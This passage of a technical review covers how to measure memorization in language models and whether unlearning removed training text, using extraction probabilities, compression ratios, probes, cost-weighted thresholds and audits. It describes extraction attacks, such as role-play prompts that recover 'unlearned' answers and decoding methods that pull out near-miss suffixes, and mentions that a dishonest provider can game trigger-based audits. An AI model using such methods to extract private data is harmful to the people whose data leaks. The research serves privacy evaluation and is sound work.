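A model can assign a passage a much higher probability than comparable unseen text and still be so unlikely to generate it that no user will ever see it. Someone who wants a home address kept out of a chatbot's answers may not mind this remaining memorization. Under the extraction rule, the threshold therefore depends on how many attempts a person could realistically make and what chance of extraction the evaluator will accept.

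### One greedy attempt at 50 tokens

The older convention is the exact greedy match described in the first section, which gives the model one attempt, usually at a 50-token suffix. The test takes little compute and is repeatable. According to Hayes and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues tested prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens in 2022, while the Pythia developers used 32 tokens for both prefix and suffix.

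Greedy decoding misses leaks because the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable text. Suppose a model gives "the" a 55% probability as the next word and "our" a 45% probability. After "our", it completes a memorized address with 90% probability. After "the", it has many possible continuations, none above 10%. The address has an overall probability of 40.5%, and no text that starts with "the" exceeds 5.5%. Greedy decoding still picks "the", so it never produces the address. This happened in the Pythia 12B example above, where the true suffix was more probable as a whole than the greedy output.

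Testing with a single attempt also understates what a persistent user can extract. People can often check a phone or credit card number by other means, so a correct output after 20 wrong ones can do as much harm as a correct first one.

### From attempts to a threshold

Hayes and colleagues replaced the single attempt with a number of attempts, $n$, and a required probability of success, $p$. Let $q$ be the generation probability of the suffix. One attempt fails with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. A sequence is $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if

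$$1-(1-q)^n \ge p, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If a suffix has a generation probability of 0.001, a user needs $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.999) \approx 2{,}994.2$ attempts, or 2,995 after rounding up, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but the chance of seeing the suffix within 1,000 attempts is only 63%.

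| Generation probability | Attempts for a 10% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 11 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 10,536 | 69,315 | 299,572 |

The evaluator can compute $q$ in one pass with teacher forcing instead of making these attempts. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. For these models, $q$ is the product of the probabilities of the true tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills it in.

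An evaluator can also start from a budget and solve for the threshold on $q$:

$$\tau = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}$$

With 100,000 attempts, the threshold is about 1 in 33,000 for $p = 95\%$ and about 1 in 2 million for $p = 5\%$. A high $p$ is needed to show that a text is extractable, and a low one to show that it is gone. For example, a passage with a generation probability of 1 in 100,000 is below the 95% threshold, yet 100,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing it.

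Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for $n$ and $p$, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker can send and ensuring that extraction would take more, if necessary by limiting the number of requests. Such a limit has no effect on someone who has downloaded the model. The provider of a popular service also has to count all users' attempts together. If 10,000 people each submit the same prompt ten times, that makes 100,000 attempts.

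### Greedy and sampled extraction rates

To see how much the greedy test misses, Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of the Pythia models. They used 50 tokens as the prefix and 50 as the suffix, and compared one greedy attempt with top-k sampling ($k = 40$).

| Model | Extractable in one greedy attempt | Maximum under top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.30% | 9.04% |
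| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The sampled rate has a maximum because top-k sampling can never produce some of the suffixes. Below that maximum, whether the sampled rate exceeds the greedy rate depends on the number of attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, it does so after about 17 attempts if the required chance of success is 50%, and after about 169 if it is 99.9%. Larger models need fewer attempts. At a required chance of 90%, Pythia 1B takes 150 attempts to exceed its greedy rate and Pythia 12B takes 40.

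The greedy rate can therefore also overstate what ordinary users see. With fewer than ten attempts and a high $p$, the sampled rate is close to zero. In the invented example of the first section, Model A reproduces its sentence every time under greedy decoding, but the generation probability is only 2.4%, so someone who samples needs 124 attempts for a 95% chance of generating it at least once.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but for any given $n$ and $p$, sampling extracts more of the emails from GPT-Neo.

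A large enough budget could also produce text that the model never memorized. To check this, Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that was not in the training data. With 500,000 attempts and $p = 90\%$, Pythia 2.8B could generate 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the Enron ones. At $p = 10\%$, the rate for unseen emails was effectively zero up to 50,000 attempts. Spam differs from office email, but the gap between the two rates is large enough that predictability is unlikely to explain most of the Enron matches.

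### Counting the tokens that need correcting

In 2026, Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, proposed a score for sequences that greedy decoding only just misses. Their k/n-correction gives the number of tokens, $k$, in a suffix of $n$ tokens that the model does not rank first when given the true preceding tokens. (This $k$ has nothing to do with top-k sampling.)

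One example is the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given everything up to "456", the model continues with "666", so the greedy test records a failure to extract the number. But given the 7 as well, the model completes the number with "89". An attacker could find the 7 by trying the other nine digits in place of the first 6.

The ratio $k/n$ equals one minus the memorization accuracy of the suffix, and $k = 0$ is an exact greedy match. Chen and Shokri describe around 90% of training sequences as partly memorized, and find that the average $k$ falls as Pythia models get larger. The 90% figure should be interpreted with caution. GPT-Neo models rank the correct token first for about a third of the tokens in unseen text, so a suffix with six misses in ten tokens may not be memorized at all.

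Their extraction results are better evidence. They built a decoding method that uses a second model to find tokens to which the target model gives unusually high probability. With prefixes of more than 100 tokens, it recovered some ten-token suffixes that needed one or two corrections and that greedy decoding had missed. The method needs only the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens, which some commercial services disclose, and no access to the model's parameters.

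A threshold based on $k$ has the same weakness as one based on memorization accuracy, because both ignore how probable the missed tokens are. Generation probability gives a better estimate of how many samples a user would need to extract the sequence.

### Memorized but out of reach

Text can also be memorized without being extractable. Cooper and colleagues measured the difference for *The Da Vinci Code* on Llama 3.1 70B. They took overlapping 100-token passages from the novel, used the first 50 tokens of each as the prefix, and scored the 50-token suffix that followed. They then computed how much of the book was covered by suffixes that met a given standard.

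With 100,000 attempts per suffix and a required success rate of 95%, 12.3% of the book could be extracted verbatim. Allowing differences of up to five tokens raised this to 18.7%. But 68.5% of the book scored above the memorization threshold, which came from a newer book by the same author instead of a conformal test. The passages nearest that threshold would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to extract, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

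So more than half of the novel is memorized by this standard but cannot practically be extracted by ordinary sampling. Borderline passages explain only part of this, because 55.6% of the book still passes when the threshold is 100,000 times higher. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a sequence "extractably memorized" only if it scores above matched unseen text and someone could generate it within a realistic budget.

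Whether the passages in between count as forgotten depends on the purpose of the deletion request. A publisher who only wants to stop a chatbot from reciting the novel could accept them as forgotten, but a court that treats a copy inside the model as an infringement, as the Munich court did with Suno, might not.

Other kinds of extraction could exceed the 12.3%. Cooper and colleagues mention another decoding procedure that extracts some low-probability sequences with about as much computation as 20 samples, and their definition counts any procedure that uses an amount of computation comparable to the budget. But their test supplies 50 tokens of the true text for every suffix, so it assumes someone who already has parts of the book.

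### Text from a shorter prompt

All of these measurements start from the text that comes before the suffix. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, search for the prompt instead. Their adversarial compression ratio (ACR) divides the length of a text $y$ by the length of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model output $y$ under greedy decoding, both in tokens:

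$$\mathrm{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

A text counts as memorized if the ratio of its token count to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1. The reasoning is that a prompt with fewer tokens than the text can't contain all of it, so the model must supply the rest. For example, a four-token prompt produces the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", for a ratio of 3. A search can't try every prompt, so it may miss a shorter one and underestimate the ratio.

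Schwarzschild and colleagues don't argue that 1 is the right threshold, and they mention alternatives, such as how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the same text. They also set aside prompts like "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a long output from a few tokens without showing that the model memorized any document.

The ratio can expose suppression that a greedy completion test misses. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of the data. After 16 steps, the model no longer completed any of the unlearned answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. They also instructed a chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotations. The search still found a prompt that produced the quotation, and it was nearly the same length as the one needed without the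 instruction.

Two checks on Pythia models produced no false positives. None of 100 random token strings had a ratio above 1, and neither did any sentence taken from Associated Press articles from November 2023, which are newer than the training data.

Cooper and colleagues found a 22-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce a 23-token remark Jalen Brunson made in 2026, after the model was trained. The ratio of output length to prompt length is 1.05. For the famous Wayne Gretzky line, a 14-token prompt produced 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21.

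Cooper and colleagues had relaxed the condition for success, which qualifies this false alarm. In 11 of 16 runs, the original program had reported success for a prompt that then failed to reproduce the text under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability of at least 90% per token, using the geometric mean. A 23-token text at exactly that average has an 8.9% chance of being generated. The Brunson result therefore shows that a ratio of 1 is an unsafe threshold when an evaluator accepts a high average token probability in place of exact reproduction, but it doesn't refute the strict definition.

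The prompt for the Brunson remark also contained many of the remark's words. Cooper and colleagues suggest penalizing such overlap but haven't validated a penalty. Another option is to set the threshold using the ratios of comparable unseen sentences, as in the conformal test. A ratio of 1.05 might be ordinary for such sentences.

### Passages that return without new exposure

A low score at one point in training may not last. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed passages through the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They chose passages that appeared only once, early in each model's training, and that a compression program could hardly shrink, which excludes simple repeated patterns. They also checked that no other training text shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with a passage. At regular intervals during training, they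 gave the model 32 tokens from a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the 64 tokens it generated next into the true text.

The number of edits rose and fell for individual passages, with no general trend toward forgetting. Some passages needed more than 50 edits after 10,000 training steps but fewer than ten at some point in the next 10,000, although the model had not been trained on them again.

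Duan and colleagues call these latent memories and could also recover them without further training. They made 200 copies of the model, each with small random changes to the parameters, and kept the best output. This recovered latent memories but not passages that the model had failed to memorize or had not yet been trained on, so choosing the best of 200 outputs doesn't by itself explain the result.

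Duan and colleagues drew 200 continuations at each of four temperatures and did not recover the memorized passages, so an evaluator who relied on those 800 samples would have declared them forgotten. But the model's loss on these passages was much lower than on passages it had not memorized. Computing the probability of the true text is therefore a better test than counting successes in a few hundred samples, and it takes less compute.

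"Without new exposure" may be too strong for some of these cases. One published example is an automatic message from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The model's later outputs include an instruction, absent from the target text, to type a command for joining another channel. The model probably learned this instruction from other versions of the message that share fewer than 30 consecutive tokens with the target. The experiment concerns ordinary training, so it doesn't show that a passage would return after deliberate unlearning.

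Other researchers have reported similar recoveries after unlearning. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) cites two examples. Hu and colleagues found that harmless further fine-tuning brought back content that unlearning had seemed to remove, and Zhang and colleagues found that quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, can reverse unlearning by itself. Such a recovery is good evidence that the model retained the text if the fine-tuning data did not contain the text and a model that never saw the text cannot produce it after the same treatment.

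### Traces in the model's activations

Rupa and Andy looked for memorization without generating any text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases the model could not reproduce. The probe used activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing a text. One pair was the MIT software licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted", and a paraphrase that begins "Permission is explicitly denied".

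They trained the probe on all pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair, so it could not succeed by recognizing the wording of a particular passage. Because any two versions of a text differ somewhat, they subtracted the accuracy of a second probe that distinguished between two unmemorized paraphrases. The difference averaged 35 percentage points in Pythia 70M, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral 7B.

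They then tested whether unlearning removes this signal. On a small model they had trained to recall one sentence, five published unlearning methods left the probe at 100% accuracy. Four methods gave the same pattern on Pythia 70M, although they drastically changed the model's output.

It is doubtful that the signal represents stored text. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe uses from the activations of one layer, the probe's advantage there fell from 64 to 16 points, but the model could still recite the passages. An untrained version of Pythia 70M, with random parameters, still gave an average advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model in the same test. More than half of the trained model's average advantage could therefore come from the texts and the model's architecture. Rupa and Andy point out that the advantage peaks in different layers in the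 two versions, so training does seem to contribute to the advantage. Still, an evaluator who counted any advantage as retention would conclude that an untrained model remembers the licence.

### Traces in neighbouring text

In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) look for traces of a forgotten passage by computing the model's loss on the passage and on slightly altered versions, with some tokens replaced by similar ones. After unlearning, the loss tends to vary less among these versions than among versions of retained or unseen text.

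They trained a classifier on such measurements to recognize forgotten passages. Averaged over their experiments, its AUC was 0.81 (0.5 is chance), while other scores that need only the model's inputs and outputs ranged from 0.41 to 0.64. The classifier's AUC was 0.72 with reworded passages.

The classifier's scores varied widely around this average. On WMDP, a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge, it was almost perfect after one unlearning method, but it scored 0.54 to 0.58 on TOFU with a 5% forget set and 0.57 to 0.59 on MUSE's books. The classifier also needs labelled examples of forgotten, retained and unseen text, up to 1,000 per benchmark, which an outside attacker may not have.

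Like the earlier attack with reworded neighbours, the method of Cohen and colleagues requires the full text of the passage and can reveal only that someone had it removed. Even a perfect result would therefore not mean that someone could extract the passage.

### High forget quality, successful attacks

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompting could still extract answers from unlearned models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU and used four methods to unlearn the 40 questions about two of its fictional authors. A second model then wrote prompts in eight styles, including role-play and multiple choice, and revised those that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

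| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| None | – | 87.5% |

All four methods easily passed TOFU's forget quality threshold of 0.05, and three scored above 0.91, yet about three quarters or more of the attacks succeeded. After unlearning with NPO, for example, the model reproduced verbatim a 27-word sentence about an invented writer's parents and their influence on his style.

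Clever prompts explain only part of this, since prompts that asked the question directly worked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. A more basic reason may be that forget quality does not measure the text the model generates and is easy to pass with only 40 questions.

The success rates are harder to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues give no rate for a model that never saw the two authors. Such a model could guess some answers. Their main example is the birthplace of a writer named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose name suggests the correct answer, Kuwait City.

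The scoring model also made mistakes. A human reader checked ten selected answers and agreed with seven of its classifications. In one case, the unlearned model gave a writer's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. This invented answer scored 0.739 and counted as a leak. In another case, a correct answer scored 0.190 and did not count. Running the same prompts on one of TOFU's retrained models would show how many successes come from guesses and scoring errors.

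Translated questions produced far fewer leaks. Gupta and colleagues asked the models the questions in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 answers passed the threshold, none of them in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. But they measured these leaks by word overlap with the reference answer, which may miss a correct answer in another script.

### Naming the procedure and the budget

No finite series of tests can rule out every method of extraction. Requiring that no prompt can ever produce the text would make little sense, because even a model that has never seen a passage can repeat it when the prompt contains it. When a test fails to produce the text, the result applies only to the methods and number of attempts the evaluator used.

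A usable verdict therefore has to specify the extraction procedure and the number of attempts. For example, a verdict could be that a model prompted with the 50 tokens before a suffix, using top-k sampling with $k = 40$, has at most a 5% chance of producing that suffix in 100,000 attempts. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check this by computing the probability of generating the suffix in one attempt and comparing it with the threshold of about 1 in 2 million. The verdict doesn't cover what other prompts, further fine-tuning or changes to the parameters would bring out.

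The test should use procedures that match the access people have to the model. For a model behind a commercial service, the evaluator should at least try repeated sampling, rewritten prompts, and any method that uses the token probabilities the service discloses. Hayes and colleagues limited their study to users with this kind of access and left stronger attackers to later work. For a model that anyone can download, the test should also include fine-tuning, quantization, and small changes to the parameters.

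The verdict also applies only to the model version the evaluator tested. If latent memories can return during ordinary training, a developer has to repeat the test after updating the model, even when the new training data do not contain the passage.

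## False alarms against missed leaks

The scores of forgotten and retained sequences usually overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some sequences. Suppose scores are normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for forgotten sequences and 2.57 for retained ones.

| Threshold | Forgotten sequences judged retained (false alarms) | Retained sequences judged forgotten (missed leaks) |
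|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 10% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 67% |

Raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.33 prevents nine out of ten false alarms but misses four times as many leaks. Only a better score, which moves the two distributions further apart, would reduce both errors. With a given score, the evaluator has to decide which error does more harm.

### Putting a cost on each error

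Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{ML}$ the cost of a missed leak. For a sequence with score $s$, the verdict "retained" has an expected cost of $C_{FA} \cdot P(\text{forgotten} \mid s)$, and the verdict "forgotten" has an expected cost of $C_{ML} \cdot P(\text{retained} \mid s)$. By Bayes' rule, "retained" is the cheaper verdict when

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{retained})}{p(s \mid \text{forgotten})} \;>\; \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{ML}} \cdot \frac{P(\text{forgotten})}{P(\text{retained})}$$

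The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the score is among retained sequences as among forgotten ones. The right side is the ratio of the penalties for the two errors, multiplied by the prior odds, which are the number of forgotten sequences for each retained one before anyone looks at the scores.

Suppose a model still retains 50 of 1,000 sequences. A strict threshold catches 60% of the retained sequences with a false-alarm rate of 1%, while a loose one catches 90% with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

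| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 950 forgotten sequences | 9.5 | 95 |
| Missed leaks among 50 retained sequences | 20 | 5 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 29.5 | 100 |
| Total cost if a missed leak costs 10 | 209.5 | 145 |

The strict threshold is better when both errors count equally, and the loose one is better when a missed leak counts ten times as much as a false alarm. They perform equally well when a missed leak counts 5.7 times as much.

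The cost rule also gives the best threshold. The prior odds are 950 to 50, or 19, so if both errors are equally bad, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 19. For the two invented distributions, that puts the threshold at a score of 2.43. If a missed leak is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio only has to exceed 1.9, and the threshold drops to 1.53.

The prior odds that a sequence was retained can matter as much as the harm from each kind of error. If the model retained 500 of the 1,000 sequences, the strict threshold would produce 205 errors and the loose one 100, so the loose one would be better even if both kinds of error were equally harmful. The odds may well be like these in a deletion audit, because every sequence in the forget set was in the training data and the unlearning may have failed.

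When retained text is rare, even a very accurate test produces many false alarms. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) trained probes on Pythia 1B's activations for a million memorized tokens and a million others, and the probes told the two kinds apart with 99.9% accuracy. If only one token in a thousand were memorized and a probe were equally accurate on both kinds, testing a million tokens would produce 999 correct detections and 999 false alarms.

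### Researchers and people who request deletion

According to Cooper and colleagues, memorization researchers normally guard against false alarms because they consider overclaiming memorization worse than underclaiming it. Cooper and colleagues also note that such research is now frequently cited in litigation. A researcher who misses some memorized passages can still report a valid lower bound, but a false claim of memorization could mislead a court.

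A deletion request changes the consequences of both errors. If the evaluator misses a leak, the company tells the person who made the request that an address is gone when the model can still produce it, and that person usually can't check. A false alarm leads the company to do some unnecessary unlearning, which may reduce the model's quality.

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) measured memorization by comparing a model's continuation with the true one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap in runs of one to four words. They counted a continuation as memorized if it scored above 0.75. In the appendix, they write that they set the threshold high "so as to avoid false-negatives", but a high threshold avoids false positives. Every example they examined above 0.75 was clearly memorized, and so were some below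 it, which the threshold missed. In the same passage, they correctly describe the result as a lower bound on memorization.

They took the opposite approach when they built a filter to stop a model from reproducing its training data. The filter blocks any token that would complete a ten-token run on a list. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes flags a run that isn't on the list but never misses one that is. With the filter on, a six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced four documents word for word, down from more than 12,000. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the list did not include them.

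The filter also blocked harmless phrases, such as the full names of well-known laws. In a dataset of summaries of US bills, 88.6% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked run of text. The filter still missed leaks when the model reproduced training text with small changes in spelling or punctuation.

### Predicting what a larger model will memorize

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who wants to know in advance whether a large model will memorize certain sensitive passages. The engineer trains a smaller model on the same data and checks what it memorizes. A false alarm wastes the money spent on the small model, but after a missed leak the engineer pays to train a large model that may expose the passages.

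"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" tested whether the sequences a smaller Pythia model memorizes predict which ones the 12-billion-parameter model will memorize. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized sequences that the larger model also memorized. Recall is the share of the larger model's memorized sequences that the smaller model also memorized.

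| Smaller model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% |

High precision is of little use to this engineer because the 70M model, despite giving few false alarms, misses four fifths of what the largest model memorizes. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against relying on small models for this. Checking the 12B model partway through training did not help much either. Recall was 50.0% after 23 million of the 146 million training sequences and reached 91.6% only after 126 million, when most of the money had been spent.

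An engineer could improve recall by relaxing the test for the small model, for instance by counting a sequence as memorized if at least 24 of the 32 tokens are correct. This can only add sequences to the list of warnings, so recall could not fall, though precision probably would.

### What stricter unlearning costs

How much a false alarm matters depends partly on how much unlearning harms the model. Jang and colleagues measured this harm at both of their stopping points, the looser one based on OPT's scores and the stricter one on the unseen-text rule. They tested accuracy on nine benchmarks and scored dialogue by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference reply.

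| Model | MA on the forget set, laxer → stricter | Benchmark accuracy | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 50.1% → 27.4% | 42.6% → 39.9% | 8.0 → 2.6 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 62.2% → 30.4% | 49.7% → 49.7% | 11.6 → 8.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 66.0% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 12.5 → 11.1 |

The smallest model had a dialogue score of 9.4 before unlearning, so most of the damage came between the two stopping points. The largest model lost much less. If this pattern continues, meeting a strict standard of forgetting will damage larger models less, but three small models from 2021 are weak evidence for that.

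The damage also depends on the type of text and how many sequences the model unlearns at once. After ten passes on eight sequences, the 1.3B model's average accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points when the sequences were emails and by 4.5 points when they came from patents. Unlearning 128 sequences at once did substantial harm, while unlearning the same sequences in four groups of 32 did almost none. A company can therefore reduce the damage from false alarms by unlearning in small groups, which makes a looser threshold more practical.

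### How many unseen texts the average rule flags

The false-alarm rate of the unseen-text rule is the share of unseen text that scores above the average for unseen text. This share depends on the shape of the score distribution.

If the distribution is symmetric, half of all unseen sequences are above the average. If a few very high scores pull the average up, fewer are. For an exponential distribution, the share is $1/e$, or 37%, whatever the average. For a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share is

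$$P(\text{score} > \text{average}) = \Phi(-\sigma/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 31% for $\sigma = 1$ and 16% for $\sigma = 2$. Skew in the other direction raises the share above half. If 80% of unseen texts have a memorization accuracy (MA) of 40% and the rest have one of 10%, the average is 34%, and 80% of them exceed it.

Most unseen text produces no ten-token matches, so the distribution of extraction likelihood (EL) probably has a long tail of high values. If 90% of unseen sequences had an EL of zero and the rest had an EL of 55%, the average would be 5.5% and only 10% of sequences would exceed that average. But a sequence counts as forgotten only if it passes both the EL test and the memorization accuracy (MA) test. If the false-alarm rate were 10% on EL and 50% on MA, between 50% and 60% of unseen sequences would count as retained.

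Judging a group of 32 sequences by its average score doesn't lower the false alarm rate. The average has a nearly symmetric distribution even when individual scores don't. If individual scores are exponentially distributed, 48% of groups made up entirely of unseen text would fail.

The rule therefore guards strongly against missed leaks, though nobody chose how strongly. In the invented example at the start of this section, the average for forgotten sequences is 0, where the likelihood ratio is 0.037. With prior odds of 19, a threshold at that point is right only if a missed leak is about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. With even odds, it must be 27 times as bad. A company might accept either ratio for medical records, but probably not for a software licence.

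### Starting from "still retained"

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the evidence against it is strong. The conformal test described earlier starts from the hypothesis that the model never saw the sequence, so it limits false alarms. To certify forgetting, an evaluator should instead start from the hypothesis that the model still retains the sequence, and count the sequence as forgotten only if it scores lower than almost all retained sequences.

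The calculation mirrors the conformal one. Let $R_1, \dots, R_M$ be sequences that the model is known to retain, scored in the same way as the tested sequence $s$:

$$\hat{p}_{\mathrm{ret}}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \mathrm{score}(R_j) \le \mathrm{score}(s)\}}{M+1}$$

If $s$ is still retained and comparable to the others, the chance that this p-value is 0.05 or less is at most 5%, so the evaluator has limited missed leaks to a chosen rate. With 39 retained sequences, the threshold is the second-lowest of their scores. If the two lowest generation probabilities are 0.3% and 2%, a passage that scores 1% has a p-value of 2/40 and counts as forgotten, but one that scores 5% does not.

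With the two invented distributions, limiting missed leaks to 5% puts the threshold at 0.93, but 18% of forgotten sequences then fail to get a certificate. A limit of 1% raises that share to 40%. When the evidence is weak, the passage stays on the list for further unlearning, whereas under the usual null hypothesis it would come off the list.

The main difficulty is finding sequences that the model is known to have retained. A developer can plant canaries, which are invented sequences added to the training data for testing, such as "The code for locker 4172 is" followed by random digits. The developer leaves some canaries out of the unlearning, and their scores in the finished model show how retained sequences score. If the model failed to memorize one of these canaries, its low score lowers the threshold, which only makes the test stricter.

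For a model that is already trained, the evaluator could set the threshold using training passages that nobody has asked to delete. Selecting the passages the model reproduces best would be a mistake, because their high scores would raise the threshold and make it too easy to declare other text forgotten.

Even good canaries show only how an untouched sequence scores, and a partly unlearned sequence may score lower and still leak. If unlearning reduces a passage's generation probability from 60% to 1%, the passage may score below every canary, yet a user would still get it about once in a hundred attempts. The evaluator should therefore also require the generation probability to be below an extraction limit.

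### Equivalence tests

Many tests of unlearning, including the three-sample test of Ribero and colleagues and the 0.05 rule of Maini and colleagues, assume that unlearning succeeded unless the data show otherwise. A model may therefore pass only because there was too little data to detect a failure.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that doesn't matter, and starts from the hypothesis that the true difference $d$ is at least that large:

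$$H_0:\ |d| \ge \delta$$

The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test has to show that $d$ is above $-\delta$ and the other that it is below $+\delta$. For example, if the unlearned model's average MA on 40 sequences is 2 percentage points higher than a retrained model's, with a standard error of 1.5 and a margin of 5 points, the test statistics are $(2+5)/1.5 = 4.7$ and $(2-5)/1.5 = -2.0$. Both exceed the critical value of about 1.7 in magnitude, so the models count as equivalent. Noisier data makes the tests harder to pass. With a standard error of 2.5, the upper statistic would be only −1.2, and the evaluator could not claim equivalence.

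*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports that TOST appears not to have been used in unlearning before, and that researchers usually call two results "similar" just by looking at them. The study tests image classifiers and uses a margin of 5 percentage points, slightly more than the 3 to 4 points by which results varied between training runs on CIFAR-10. On the harder CIFAR-100, one measure varied so much that the test would have needed about 40 image classes, four times as many as the researchers had. They used TOST to show that two methods gave similar results, so the work doesn't certify that a model has forgotten anything.

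*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models after unlearning with the original instruction-tuned models, on texts that were not meant to be forgotten. With a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, none of the measures showed equivalence. The average for similarity of plot structure in English fell from 0.98 to 0.79, clearly outside the margin. But narrative voice in Dutch also failed the test, although it fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, and the samples were small. The paper describes equivalence as "rejected", which goes too far, because a failed equivalence test doesn't show that two models differ.

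Both studies compare averages, so neither would reveal that one person's text is still memorized when most of the other text has been forgotten. An equivalence test is best suited to checking an unlearning method as a whole, with a separate check for each sequence.

### Audits with planted data

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use planted data to test whether an unlearning method works as claimed. The auditor takes a pool of data batches, trains a model on a random half of them together with the rest of the training data, and then unlearns that half. The model never trains on the other half. The auditor queries the unlearned model, guesses which batches it was trained on, and repeats the procedure many times. After perfect unlearning, about half the guesses should be right.

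The audit turns the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the limit on how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. In the simplest case, the pool has two batches and the model trains on one of them. Whichever batch that is, the unlearned model is within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, so the two possible unlearned models are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The auditor can then be right with a probability of at most

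$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+1}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 55%. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over many runs has shown that $\varepsilon$ is actually at least about 1.1.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on small images and Shakespeare's text. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$. For methods without one, including gradient ascent on the forget set and fine-tuning on the remaining data, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60, which is too large for meaningful protection.

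This audit can refute a claim of forgetting but not certify one, because its null hypothesis is that the guarantee holds. A small bound may mean that the unlearning worked or that the auditor guessed badly. The audit also needs repeated training runs, which few could afford for a large language model. Planted data is also less reliable if the provider being audited can recognize it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can game an earlier kind of check that relied on hidden triggers in the data.

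Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want companies to give users evidence that they deleted a text. Their audit score is the average drop in the text's log-probability per token from the original model to the unlearned one. The company compares this score with a calibrated threshold. The audit works well if deleted texts score much higher than retained ones. Three of the 11 unlearning methods they tested mostly fell short of their standard for this separation.

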